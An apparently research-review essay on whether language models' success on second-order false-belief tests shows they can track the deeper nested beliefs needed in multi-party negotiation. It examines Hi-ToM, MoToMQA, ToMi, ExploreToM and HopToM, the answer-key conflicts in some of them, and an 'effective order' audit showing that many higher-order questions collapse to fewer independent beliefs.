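# Higher-order theory of mind in language models and what multi-party negotiation requires

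## Nested beliefs, their orders and what a second-order test asks

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others believe, want or intend, and to use this to predict what they will do. The term goes back to David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have this ability. People use it routinely, as when a driver slows down for a pedestrian staring at a phone because the pedestrian probably doesn't know a car is coming.

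Beliefs can be about other beliefs. Ana has a belief about a price, a belief about what Ben thinks the price is, and perhaps a belief about what Ben thinks Cho thinks it is. Researchers number these layers and call them orders. Higher-order theory of mind usually means three layers or more, though authors disagree about the minimum.

Developmental psychologists and primatologists studied nested beliefs long before computer scientists did. Computer scientists took up the subject when large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to answer questions about what the characters in a story believe. Developers also run these models as agents, which act for a person or a firm with little supervision and sometimes negotiate. A model negotiating with one supplier has to follow one other party's beliefs, but a model working out a contract with three other firms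 has to follow three, including what each believes about the other two and about the model. Testing has mostly covered the simpler case. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) noted that most earlier work on language models had gone no further than second order. Whether passing a second-order test is good evidence that a model can negotiate among three or more parties depends first on what the test requires.

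### The false-belief test

In 1983 Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the experiment that most later tests copy. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. The question is where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, even though the chocolate is now in the drawer.

The test depends on moving the chocolate. If it had stayed put, a child who ignored Maxi and said where the chocolate was would also have been right. In a false-belief test, the question is what someone believes after the facts have changed without their knowledge, so reporting the facts and reporting the belief give different answers.

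PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, reprints the abstract with the results in its *Theory of Mind* entry. No child aged three to four pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, because when the four- to six-year-olds went wrong, they had forgotten the object's first location in only about 20% of cases. The youngest children aren't guessing either, since guesses would often land on the old location, and most three-year-olds name the place where the object really is, according to *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017). Some researchers claim that even infants understand false beliefs, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most still think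 theory of mind develops in the preschool years.

### John, Mary and the ice-cream van

Two years later Perner and Wimmer added a second layer of belief to the test. Hayashi's Japanese review of research on second-order belief, *「心の理論」の二次的信念に関わる再帰的な心的状態の理解とその機能*, retells their story. John and Mary are in the park, where an ice-cream man has parked his van. Mary has no money with her, so she goes home to fetch some after the man promises to stay in the park all afternoon. He then tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way he passes Mary's house and tells her too, but John does not know this. Later John calls at Mary's house, and her mother says she has gone to buy an ice cream. The test question is where John thinks she has gone.

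The correct answer is the park. John and Mary both know that the van is at the church, but John wrongly believes that Mary thinks it is at the park. A child who reports where the van is, or where Mary thinks it is, will answer "church". Only a child who follows what John thinks Mary thinks will answer "park".

In the most favourable conditions 66% of six-year-olds passed, rising to 78% at seven, 88% at eight and 94% at nine. Reminding children, just before the question, that John did not know about the conversation raised the pass rate by 19 percentage points.

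A wrong answer on this test is hard to interpret, since "church" could come from a child who ignores minds altogether or from one who follows Mary's belief but forgets John's. Arslan and colleagues changed the story to distinguish these errors. Ayla takes her brother Murat's chocolate out of a drawer and hides it in a toy box. Murat sees her through the window without her noticing. Then, with both children out of the room, their mother moves the chocolate to the TV stand. The test question is where Ayla thinks Murat will look. The correct answer is the drawer, while the toy box is where Murat believes the chocolate is and the TV stand is where it really is. Only 17% of the answers from 72 five- and six-year-olds were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% matched Murat's own belief and 29% the real location, and the rest were failures to answer. Most of the children who failed therefore took account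 of Murat's belief but not of Ayla's belief about it.

Hayashi's reason for stopping at second-order tests is that a person who can go from first to second order need only repeat the same step to reach third and fourth. On this view, the second-order test shows when the ability to take that step first appears. If this held for language models, passing a second-order test would be good evidence that a model could handle all higher orders.

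Research on children leaves unclear what the step from first-order to second-order belief requires. In 1994, Sullivan and colleagues shortened the test story, added check questions and reminders, and found that younger children could pass. They concluded that nesting one belief inside another takes no new concept, only enough capacity to follow a complicated story. Hayashi is not convinced, because even with the easier versions children pass second-order tests one or two years later than first-order ones. On Sullivan's reading, success at one order is weaker evidence of success at the next, since each extra layer adds to the load.

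### Counting the layers

The order of a question is the number of belief holders it names, not counting whoever answers it. "Where does John think Mary thinks the van is?" names two, so it is second-order. Its belief chain, which lists the belief holders from outermost to innermost, is John, then Mary. Perner and Wimmer count orders this way, as do He and colleagues.

Other authors also count the mental state of the person answering, which makes the same question one order higher. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1983 account, a subject who merely believes that the van is in the park is already at first order, because that belief is itself a mental state. Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall, who built a widely used story test for adults in 1998, counted the same way.

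| Question | Perner and Wimmer | Dennett; Kinderman and Dunbar |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the van? | zero | first |
| Where does Mary think it is? | first | second |
| Where does John think Mary thinks it is? | second | third |
| Where does Ana think John thinks Mary thinks it is? | third | fourth |

This causes confusion in the work on language models. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), who include Dunbar, use Kinderman and Dunbar's numbering. They write that children normally reach second order at the age of four or five, which is true of the test with Maxi and his chocolate but not of the one with the ice-cream van. Subtracting one does not always convert their figures to the other numbering. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the labels in Street and colleagues' test count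 every mental-state verb, including verbs that stand side by side rather than one inside the other. The statements at the two highest levels, five and six, nest only three or four mental states.

The meaning of "higher-order" also varies. He and colleagues use it for third order and above, while de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, use it for second order and above, which Hayashi treats as the general usage. A reader who misses this difference can easily overestimate the evidence. De Weerd and colleagues had simulated agents bargain in pairs over coloured chips, and found that first-order theory of mind helped only a little while second-order theory of mind helped a great deal. Street and colleagues cite that work as a sign that higher-order theory of mind goes with better negotiating. That is correct as both papers use the term, but the finding concerns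 negotiation between two parties and second-order theory of mind, the order that John and Mary's story already tests.

### Five meetings about a price

Here is a case where the extra layer carries something of its own. Ana, Ben and Cho each want to buy from the same seller, whose lowest acceptable price keeps changing. The seller announces it at five meetings, in this order:

1. Ana, Ben and Cho hear 40.
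2. Ana and Cho hear 45.
3. Ana and Ben hear 50.
4. Ana alone hears 60.
5. Ben and Cho hear 55.

The people at a meeting can see who else is there, they believe what they hear, and nobody suspects a meeting they missed.

What someone thinks depends on the last meeting that person attended. What Ana thinks Ben thinks depends on the last meeting that Ana and Ben attended together, because Ana doesn't know that Ben has heard anything since. The same goes for longer chains. This is a simple case of the rule, set out by You and colleagues, that the latest event supporting a chain determines the belief. The rule gives three first-order answers, in the first column of figures, and six second-order ones.

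| | The price itself | What Ana thinks | What Ben thinks | What Cho thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's belief about | 60 | – | 50 | 45 |
| Ben's belief about | 55 | 50 | – | 55 |
| Cho's belief about | 55 | 45 | 55 | – |

Ben and Cho are right about the price, and Ana has a false belief.

The next question is what Ana thinks Ben thinks Cho thinks the price is. Ana knows about the first four meetings, and she saw Ben at the first and the third. Cho was not at the third, so as far as Ana can tell, Ben saw Cho hear a price only at the first meeting. The answer is therefore 40, the price given at that meeting.

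If the figure at the first meeting were 35 instead of 40, all nine answers in the table would stay the same, because every person and every pair has been to a later meeting. But what Ana thinks Ben thinks Cho thinks would now be 35. The two versions of the story agree on every first- and second-order belief but disagree on a third-order one, so no method could work out the third-order belief from the other nine. Working it out requires going back to the record of who heard what, and in whose company.

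All three buyers know that the 40 is out of date, and each knows that the other two know. It survives only as the figure Ana thinks Ben attributes to Cho. At the first meeting the 40 became common knowledge, meaning that everyone knew it, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on without end, and no later meeting brought all three together to replace it. If Ana had joined the fifth meeting, that one event would have made 55 the answer to every question, and a question with three names in it would have been no harder than a question with one. You et al. call the number of distinct events behind a question's successive layers its effective order, which is three in the story as told.

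An adviser to the seller might need this figure to predict Ana's bid. Her bid will depend on what she expects Ben to offer, and Ben's offer depends on how much competition he expects from Cho. If Ana thinks Ben believes Cho has only heard 40, she will expect Ben to feel little pressure. She is wrong, because Ben knows Cho has heard 55, but the adviser has to predict her mistake in order to predict her bid.

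The example is weak evidence that three-party negotiation requires third-order beliefs, because it counts orders from the position of an outside adviser, who has to consider three people's beliefs. A model bidding as Ana only has to work out what Ben thinks Cho thinks, which is a second-order question with the same answer, 40. Going deeper would not help it. When everyone at a meeting can see everyone else, the answer depends only on which people are in the chain, and Ben and Cho, plus Ana herself, are already all three buyers. For third-order reasoning to help a participant, there has to be a fourth party or someone who learns something privately, as Murat did at the window. Real negotiations often have both.

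### Two terms from bargaining

The seller's lowest price is an example of a reservation value, the worst deal a party would still accept. For a buyer, it is the highest price they would pay. Parties usually keep their reservation values to themselves and put much of their effort in a negotiation into guessing the other side's. If the seller will take 55 and Ben would pay up to 70, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal.

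The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that nobody can improve for one party without making another worse off. When price is the only issue, every deal is on the frontier, because whatever the seller gains the buyer loses. Deals can miss the frontier once there are other terms to settle. Suppose Ben agrees to pay 57 for delivery in June, but he would much rather have the goods in May and the seller does not care which month it is. The deal beats both reservation values but is off the frontier, because delivery in May at the same price would help Ben without hurting the seller. de Weerd and colleagues compare negotiation to a pie that the parties work together to enlarge while competing over the slices. A negotiator who misreads what the others want may accept a small slice or fail to notice that the pie could have been larger.

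### The argument in three premises

The claim to be tested is that passing second-order belief tests does not show a language model to be fit to negotiate among three or more parties. It rests on three premises:

1. Groups call for beliefs beyond second order.
2. Models that pass second-order tests fail beyond them.
3. The failure costs them in negotiation.

Street and colleagues think that language models that deal with several adults at once are likely to need higher-order theory of mind, and He and colleagues consider it essential in multi-party conversation. The five meetings show that a group can produce third-order beliefs with distinct content, but not how often a negotiator needs to know those beliefs.

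You et al. tested four 2026 models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) on questions in which a different event determines each layer of belief. When the models answered without extended reasoning, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% at first order to 44.6% at second, barely changed at third (43.6%), and fell to 20.0% at fourth. The models already did poorly on these questions at second order, which does not quite match the second premise.

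The third premise is the most open to doubt. In an earlier experiment with single offers rather than rounds of haggling, de Weerd and colleagues found that agents with second-order theory of mind did better than simpler ones, and that orders above the second brought no additional advantage. If that carries over to larger groups, a model could get every third-order belief wrong and bargain just as well. A model could also bargain badly despite getting all of these beliefs right, for example because it reveals its own reservation value or never uses what it has inferred about the others.

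## Two tests beyond second order, Hi-ToM and MoToMQA

Two tests gave the first evidence on whether models that pass second-order tests fail at higher orders, and their results conflicted. In 2023, He and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on Hi-ToM and found that it did badly once beliefs were several layers deep. In a preprint the next year, Street and colleagues tested GPT-4 on MoToMQA and found that it did about as well as adults. These results are out of date, since nobody would choose GPT-4 for a negotiation today, but researchers were still running Hi-ToM in September 2026.

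### Hi-ToM

A computer program writes the Hi-ToM stories. It picks five characters, an object, and some rooms and containers from fixed lists, and builds one to three chapters from these. In each chapter the characters enter a room together and leave one at a time, and any of them may move the object before leaving. In some chapters they then lie about where it is, either to everybody or privately to one person. Each of the 120 stories has five questions, one at every order from zero to four, for a total of 600 questions with fifteen possible answers each.

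In one story, William, Jack, Charlotte, Noah and Hannah enter a hall where a carrot lies in a red basket. William, Jack and Charlotte leave in that order without touching it. Noah moves the carrot to a green envelope and leaves. Hannah moves it back to the red basket and leaves. All five then meet in a waiting room, where Charlotte announces that the carrot is in the green envelope. Hannah tells Charlotte privately that it is in a blue container. The question is where Charlotte thinks Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is.

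Common sense alone doesn't settle the answer, so every story comes with a list of rules. Characters tend to lie, and lying does not change what the liar believes. Listeners trust a speaker who left the room after they did. Everyone knows the order in which people left. William left before Charlotte, so he trusts her announcement and thinks the carrot is in the green envelope. The others also heard the announcement and know he left before her, so they all know what he now believes, and the answer is the green envelope.

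The question names four people, but Charlotte's announcement determines the answer at every level of belief. A model that worked out only what William thinks and ignored the other three people would also answer correctly.

He and colleagues also assume that speakers expect every listener to believe them, but they leave this assumption out of the rules they give the models. The omission changes the answer when the question is where Charlotte thinks Noah thinks the carrot is. If she expects him to believe her, the answer is the green envelope. Under the listed rules, she knows that he left after her and so won't trust her, which makes the answer the red basket, where the carrot was when she last saw him with it.

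He and colleagues tested four models in June 2023. They asked for each answer once on its own and once with an explanation.

| Model | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Claude-instant | 45.7% | 46.3% |
| Guanaco 65B | 33.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.5% | 35.5% |

These averages overstate GPT-4's theory of mind because they include the zero-order question of where the object really is, which it almost always got right. On orders one to four, it must have averaged just under half. Its accuracy fell as the order rose, and for the fourth order He and colleagues report only that it was above 20%. They also used a stricter measure, which credits an answer only if the model got every lower-order question about the same story right. On this measure, accuracy fell from near perfect at order zero to near zero at order four.

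Some of GPT-4's correct answers at higher orders were probably lucky. At fourth order, 59.8% of its answers repeated its first-order answer to the same story, but the correct first-order and fourth-order answers are the same in only 22.2% of stories. A model that answered every first-order question correctly and repeated those answers at fourth order would therefore score 22.2% at fourth order.

He and colleagues read 300 of the explanations, half from GPT-4 and half from GPT-3.5, and identified five common errors. The one they call insufficient reasoning depth best fits the repeated answers. For example, when asked where Jack thinks Hannah thinks William thinks the carrot is, GPT-4 named the place where Jack last saw it. Both models also confused the order of events and made commonsense mistakes. The other two errors, invented facts and spurious causes, were common in GPT-3.5 but much rarer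 in GPT-4.

He and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning barely helped. However, their sample prompt tells the model to think step by step, give the answer first and explain it afterwards. A language model writes in order, so an explanation after the answer cannot help produce that answer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence on whether working through the story first would have helped. The explanations may also be after-the-fact justifications, which weakens the classification of errors.

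### MoToMQA

MoToMQA, short for Multi-Order Theory of Mind Question & Answer, consists of seven stories that Street and colleagues had people write. Each story is about 200 words long and has three to five characters in situations such as rivalry at work or marital infidelity. Readers judge twenty statements about each story as true or false. Ten are about mental states, with one true and one false statement at each published level from two to six. The other ten are about facts in the story.

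Excluding the person answering, You et al. count levels two, three and four as first, second and third order, and levels five and six as a mix of third and fourth order.

For comparison, Street and colleagues collected 29,259 responses in April 2023 from people in the UK aged 18 to 65 whose first language was English. Each participant read one story twice and judged a single statement, so that nobody could improve with practice. The researchers took the majority answer to each statement as the human answer.

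Street and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to "true" and "false" as the next word and took the likelier word as its answer, so the models did not write anything. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to the statements about mental states.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 96 | 93 | 82 | 98 | 82 | 90 |
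| GPT-4 | 100 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 93 | 89 |
| Flan-PaLM | 100 | 95 | 79 | 77 | 71 | 84 |
| PaLM | 64 | 55 | 59 | 61 | 57 | 59 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 41 | 52 |

PaLM is a Google model from 2022, and Flan-PaLM is PaLM with further training to follow instructions. A fifth model, Google's LaMDA, answered "true" to everything and so scored 50%.

At level six, GPT-4 scored higher than the adults, 93% to 82%, a result that Street and colleagues put in their abstract. But each level has only fourteen statements about mental states, which the researchers presented under four conditions, making 56 cases. GPT-4 got 52 of them right and the adults 46. The difference is equivalent to one and a half statements, and it was not statistically significant by Street and colleagues' own test. The adults' lead at level five, 98% to 82%, was significant, so the study provides stronger evidence that the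 adults were better at level five than that GPT-4 was better at level six.

The majority vote also complicates the comparison, because the adults get full credit for a statement if more than half of them judge it correctly and no credit otherwise. The 82% is therefore the majority's score, and an individual adult could be right more or less often than that.

The factual statements check whether a wrong answer comes from a failure to follow the story. Like the statements about mental states, they get longer at each level, but they require only recall. Adults got 97.5% of them right, GPT-4 94.3% and Flan-PaLM 93.6%. All three did somewhat worse on the statements about mental states, so those seem to require more than recall. GPT-3.5 got only 62.9% of the factual statements right and PaLM 59.6%. Both also changed their answers depending on whether the question read "true or false" or "false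 or true". We can infer little about their theory of mind from their low scores on mental states, because they could hardly do the task.

GPT-4 did worse on the step from second to third order than its overall MoToMQA score suggests. Its accuracy fell from 95% at level three to 73% at level four, a statistically significant drop. Flan-PaLM's accuracy also fell significantly, from 95% to 79%. The adults' accuracy fell by less, and their drop could be due to chance. GPT-4's accuracy recovered at levels five and six, which doesn't fit a simple limit at second order. Street and colleagues looked for something unusual about the level-four statements and found nothing.

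In their 2024 preprint, Street and colleagues concluded that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity for ToM". They dropped that conclusion from the journal version of January 2026, which reports the same five models. There they write that success on MoToMQA may not carry over to dialogue or to interactions among several agents, which would include most negotiations.

### Why the verdicts differed

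The most obvious difference is how easy it is to guess correctly. A blind guess is right half the time on MoToMQA and one time in fifteen on Hi-ToM. If GPT-4 knew some of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest, its 93% on MoToMQA at level six would mean it knew 86% of the answers, and its 73% at level four would mean it knew only 46%. The same correction lowers its Hi-ToM average over orders one to four to about 44%, which is close to the corrected MoToMQA score at level four but far below the one at level six.

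A model can make an informed guess, though. Only three of the fifteen containers offered as answers to the carrot question appear in the story, so anyone who has read it has a one-in-three chance of guessing right. GPT-4 also did better on Hi-ToM's longest stories when the right answer was the first or last container in the story. On MoToMQA, a model can use general knowledge about people, which doesn't help with the carrot question. In a story about an affair, some claims about who suspects whom are more likely than others, whatever the details.

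To measure how much answer choices can matter, You et al. gave four 2026 models the same 900 questions from their own test in two formats. Claude Opus 5.5 got 34.0% right when it had to supply the answer itself and 92.4% when it could choose from seven options. Blind guessing would be right only 14% of the time, so the options must have helped in some other way, perhaps by letting the model rule out wrong answers. GPT-6 Sol hardly changed (55.4% and 58.3%), Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34.2% to 44.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 36.2% to 30.0%. Because the effect varies so much between models, no standard correction for guessing will make scores from different formats comparable.

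The two tests also used different standards of success. In MoToMQA, Street and colleagues compared GPT-4 with adults, who were far from perfect. In Hi-ToM, He and colleagues had no human scores and measured the models against 100%. Adults given the carrot story and its rules might also have done badly, which would have made GPT-4's result look less like a failure.

### Conflicting scores in 2026

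In two papers, reported accuracy on Hi-ToM ranges from 61.3% to 100% with RecToM, a method in which the model reconstructs the story from one character's point of view after another. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reported 100% with GPT-5.4 and with Qwen3.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A second paper, published in October by You and colleagues, reported much lower scores after rerunning RecToM in September on four other models: 79.8% with Claude Opus 5.5, 79.2% with GPT-6 Sol, 67.5% with Gemini 3 Flash and 61.3% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

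The scores in the two papers don't show that newer models are worse. Gemini 3 Flash, the only model in both, scored 98.5% with RecToM in the June paper and 67.5% in the October one. Its score with ordinary step-by-step prompting also fell, from 92.25% to 70.6%, so RecToM can't be the whole explanation. Something else must have differed, such as the questions, the answer key or the settings.

Hi-ToM's answer key has a serious problem. The dataset includes every question twice, once with a prompt for the answer alone and once with a prompt for an explanation as well. You and colleagues found that the two copies have different correct answers for 138 of the 600 questions. None of these conflicts are at orders zero and one, 35 are at second order, 48 at third and 55 at fourth, which is 46% of the fourth-order questions. You and colleagues do not trace the cause, but a gap in the rules like the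 one in the carrot story could give a question two defensible answers.

Hugging Face's *Upload Hi-ToM.py*, a script for loading the test, stores the type of prompt and the answer separately for each copy, so anyone who keeps only one type of prompt gets only one set of answers and can easily miss the other. If He and colleagues scored their models with the released answers, their own comparison of the two prompts scored nearly a quarter of the questions against different answers.

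If the key were wrong on all 138 disputed questions, a model that understood every story would lose 23 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 lost slightly less than that with RecToM, so errors in the key could in principle explain their entire loss. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32.5 and 38.7 points, so they must also have missed questions on which the two copies agree. If You and colleagues scored each question against both copies, a method that gives one answer per question could reach at most 88.5%. The best score in their paper, from their own method, is 87.6%. This hints that they scored that way, but they say only that they used the released answers.

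RecToM's perfect scores in June came from 400 tasks, 80 at each order. Lei and colleagues do not say how they chose the tasks or which answer key they used. The two available keys agree on only 72 third-order and 65 fourth-order questions. If the 80 tasks at each order were all different questions, at least 23 of the 400 had disputed answers, and RecToM matched the chosen key on every one. That is quite possible if one of the two keys is right throughout. Some tasks may instead have been two copies of the same question, in which case there may have been no disputed answers.

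Differences in how the researchers ran the models could also matter. Lei and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash at high reasoning effort, while You and colleagues did not ask for extended thinking in their main runs. But RecToM's score fell only from 98.5% to 97.25% when Lei and colleagues used low effort. You and colleagues also adapted the prompts. In their tests, RecToM did no better than ordinary step-by-step prompting on any of the four models, whereas in June it had added between 6 and 24 points. I expect the adapted prompts explain some of that difference.

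 Running both versions on the 462 undisputed questions would show how much.

The June scores without RecToM only modestly support the idea that models break down beyond second order. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-5.4 scored 88.75% at first order, 60% at second, 68.75% at third and 71.25% at fourth, so it did worst at second order. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% at second order to 83.75% at fourth, and Qwen3.5 fell from 88.75% to 85%. These declines may be small partly because many fourth-order questions resemble the one about the carrot, where a single announcement settles all four layers.

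## How many separate beliefs a question really tests

You et al. devised a measure to identify questions that, like the one about the carrot, name more people than a model has to keep track of. They applied it to four existing tests and found this weakness in most of the questions they checked, including most of those in two tests that go no further than second order.

### Effective order

For each prefix of the belief chain, the measure identifies the latest event in the story that settles it. The question's effective order is the number of different events identified.

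An event settles a prefix with one name if it changed that person's belief. It settles a longer prefix if the first person witnessed it and believes that the second did too, and so on down the chain. These beliefs about who witnessed the event can be mistaken. If Ana wrongly thinks Ben overheard the seller, what he supposedly heard settles what she thinks he thinks.

For a chain of k people, let s₁ be the event that settles the first prefix, s₂ the event that settles the second, and so on up to sₖ for the whole chain. The effective order r is

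r = |{s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}|

where the bars mean the number of different events in the set. It can't be larger than k, and a full-order question is one where r equals k.

In the story of the five meetings, the question was what Ana thinks Ben thinks Cho thinks the price is. Each of its three prefixes traces back to a different meeting, so its effective order is three.

| Prefix | Latest event that settles it | Price |
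|---|---|---|
| Ana | fourth meeting | 60 |
| Ana, Ben | third meeting | 50 |
| Ana, Ben, Cho | first meeting | 40 |

If all three buyers attended all five meetings, the fifth would settle every prefix and the effective order would fall to one.

The sequence of names also affects the effective order. What Ben thinks Cho thinks Ana thinks is also 40 in the original story, but the fifth meeting determines both what Ben thinks and what he thinks Cho thinks, so this question has an effective order of only two. Of the six questions that name each buyer once, four have an effective order of three and the other two have an order of two.

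### How layers collapse

You et al. say that layers collapse when one event settles several of them, and they identify three causes. The most common in Hi-ToM, accounting for 54% of the collapsed layers, is that people share an event. For example, Ben and Cho both attend the fifth meeting, so adding Cho to a question about Ben doesn't test a separate belief.

Another 33% come from gaps in which nothing relevant changes. If the seller had discussed delivery dates with Ana at the fourth meeting, she would have attended a meeting that Ben missed. But her belief about the price and her belief about what Ben thinks the price is would both still come from the third meeting.

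In the remaining 13%, somebody reports a mental state outright. If Ben tells Ana that he and Cho both think the price is 50, and she believes him, his remark determines both what she thinks Ben thinks and what she thinks Ben thinks Cho thinks.

A correct answer to a collapsed question can still reflect careful reading, because a reader has to check that all three buyers were at the last meeting to know that it settles everything. But a careless reader who just reports the last price gives the same answer and gets the same score.

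A model can answer a full-order question correctly without tracking every belief if the answer matches that of a simpler question. If the seller had announced 55 instead of 40 at the first meeting, the question about Ana, Ben and Cho would still have an effective order of three. But the right answer would also be the real price, so a model could give it while ignoring all three names. In Hi-ToM, the right answer matches either the answer to a shorter prefix or the object's real location in 66.7% of second-order questions and 85.0% of fourth-order ones.

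Perner and Wimmer's ice-cream van story avoids both problems. Its two layers of belief depend on separate events, since the ice-cream man first promises to stay in the park and later tells John that he is leaving. Any simpler reasoning gives a wrong answer. Both problems are much more common in tests that computer programs generate in bulk.

### The audit of existing tests

The audit includes two tests not yet described here, ToMi and ExploreToM. Matthew Le, Y-Lan Boureau and Maximilian Nickel released ToMi in 2019. It consists of short computer-generated stories in which people enter rooms, leave them and move objects, much as in Maxi's story. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, which uses a program to search for stories that language models get wrong. Its characters can also talk in private, spy on one another or get distracted.

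You et al. worked out the effective order of the questions at each test's highest level. For ExploreToM, they covered only location questions, which make up about a third of its second-order questions.

| Test | Highest order | Questions | Mean effective order | Full-order questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | second | 1,998 | 1.36 | 36.2% |
| ExploreToM | second | 3,298 | 1.07 | 6.6% |
| Hi-ToM | fourth | 120 | 2.07 | 2.5% |

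The figure for Hi-ToM is three questions out of 120. One or two events are enough to answer 89 of the 120. The problem gets worse with depth, as the share of Hi-ToM's questions that are full-order falls from 40.0% at second order to 9.2% at third order.

The figures for ToMi and ExploreToM matter more for the argument about negotiation because these are second-order tests. When one event settles both layers of a second-order question, the answer is the same as for the first-order question about the first person named. A model capable only of perfect first-order reasoning would get at least 63.8% of ToMi's second-order questions right and at least 93.4% of the ExploreToM questions in the audit. A good score on either test therefore doesn't establish even second-order reasoning.

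The audit depends on correctly encoding who witnessed what. To check their encodings, You and colleagues used them to derive answers and compared these with the published ones. The answers matched on 98.5% of the ExploreToM location questions and on all 550 ToMi questions labelled as requiring theory of mind, but on only 68.0% of the other 1,448 ToMi questions. The researchers attribute the mismatches to known errors in ToMi's answer key. If some of the encodings are wrong instead, the 36.2% figure could be inaccurate.

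Random story generation tends to produce collapsed questions. Sclar and colleagues generated 1,000 random stories from ToMi's three kinds of action, and for 91% to 95% of the questions the answer would be the same whichever character the question was about. They tried to avoid this in ExploreToM, where the answer depends on the character in about half of the questions. This condition is weaker than full order. "Does Anne think that Charles knows the apple is salted?" meets it if the answer would be different for Beth, even when a single event determines both what Anne knows and what she thinks Charles knows.

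MoToMQA's handwritten stories have no log of events, so You and colleagues had a language model identify the event behind each layer, which makes this part of the audit less certain. The mean effective order was 1.00 at published level two, 1.07 at level three, 1.50 at levels four and five, and 2.00 at level six. At level three, which is second order, a single event is enough to decide 13 of the 14 statements. No statement above that level is full-order. For 10 of the 21 true statements that nest three or more mental states, the story states outright what the character thinks someone else thinks.

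GPT-4's 93% at level six therefore came from statements that depend on two events on average, so the score is much weaker evidence of higher-order reasoning than the level suggests. However, effective order does not explain why GPT-4 did worse at level four than at level five, since both levels average 1.50.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had a language model propose simple rules for guessing the answers and tested each rule on a separate sample of questions. Four of the eight datasets, including ToMi, ExploreToM and Hi-ToM, had serious shortcuts. In ExploreToM, two rules, naming the only room in the story and naming the last container mentioned, together got 87% of answers right. In Hi-ToM, naming the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left got 95% right overall and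 99% at third and fourth order.

That 99% is hard to reconcile with the other audit. In Hi-ToM stories where nobody makes claims about the object, the rule gives the answer to the shortest prefix. You and colleagues report that the right fourth-order answer matches a shorter prefix or the real location in only 89.3% of those stories. The rule could therefore be right on at most 93% of all fourth-order questions, even if it were right in every story with claims. The difference may come from the sample Zhong and colleagues used or from Hi-ToM's conflicting answer keys.

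Zhong and colleagues also showed that a model can master such a test without gaining a more general skill. They used three methods to train a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model on ExploreToM. Its ExploreToM score rose from 62% to between 94% and 96%, while its Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to about 35%. The Hi-ToM score does not always fall. When Sclar and colleagues trained a small version of Meta's Llama model on ExploreToM questions, it rose from 30% to 59%. Hi-ToM has shortcuts of its own, so neither change is strong evidence about higher-order reasoning, but the Qwen result is still a reason not to treat a near-perfect score on one test as a sign of general ability.

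### HopToM

In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues limited their main experiments to second order because every higher-order dataset they knew of had heavy shortcuts. HopToM, which You and colleagues published in October, is an attempt at a higher-order dataset without them. They decided who would witness what, and which questions to ask, before writing any stories.

The researchers designed ten plots involving events such as secret observation, lies, honest mistakes and news that arrives late. They wrote ten variants of each plot, changing the names, settings and objects but keeping the same pattern of beliefs, and told each variant once as a narrative and once as a dialogue. Each of the resulting 200 texts has nine questions. Five are certified questions, one at each order from one to five, and the researchers checked by hand that a different event settles each prefix. The other four are controls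 at orders two to five, in which layers collapse or the answer matches a lower-order one. The full set has 1,000 certified questions and 800 controls. In the main version, a model has to supply its own answers.

The table shows the percentage of certified questions that each of four models answered correctly in September 2026 under direct prompting, meaning without extended thinking or instructions to reason step by step.

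| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Average | 73.5 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 20.0 | 21.9 |

Accuracy falls in two steps, from first to second order and from third to fourth. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did better at third order than at second. This may be partly because the 200 questions at each order come from only ten patterns of belief, so one unusually hard pattern can lower a score by up to ten points.

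Extended thinking, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, raised the average to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth, eliminating about half of the errors at fourth order. You et al. report scores with thinking only for these two orders, so it is unclear whether accuracy still drops after second order when models think first. These scores are probably more relevant to a negotiating agent, since a developer who cares about the outcome has good reason to let the model think.

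Claude Opus 5.5's low scores under direct prompting are hard to interpret, because its accuracy on the narrative versions of these questions rose to 89.2% when it could choose from seven options. The wrong options were other states of the same object from the same plot and could include its real state or the answer to a shorter prefix, so the model could not reliably answer correctly just by picking something from the story. Unless it was just ruling out wrong answers, it may be able to follow many of these beliefs but often fail to produce the answer without options.

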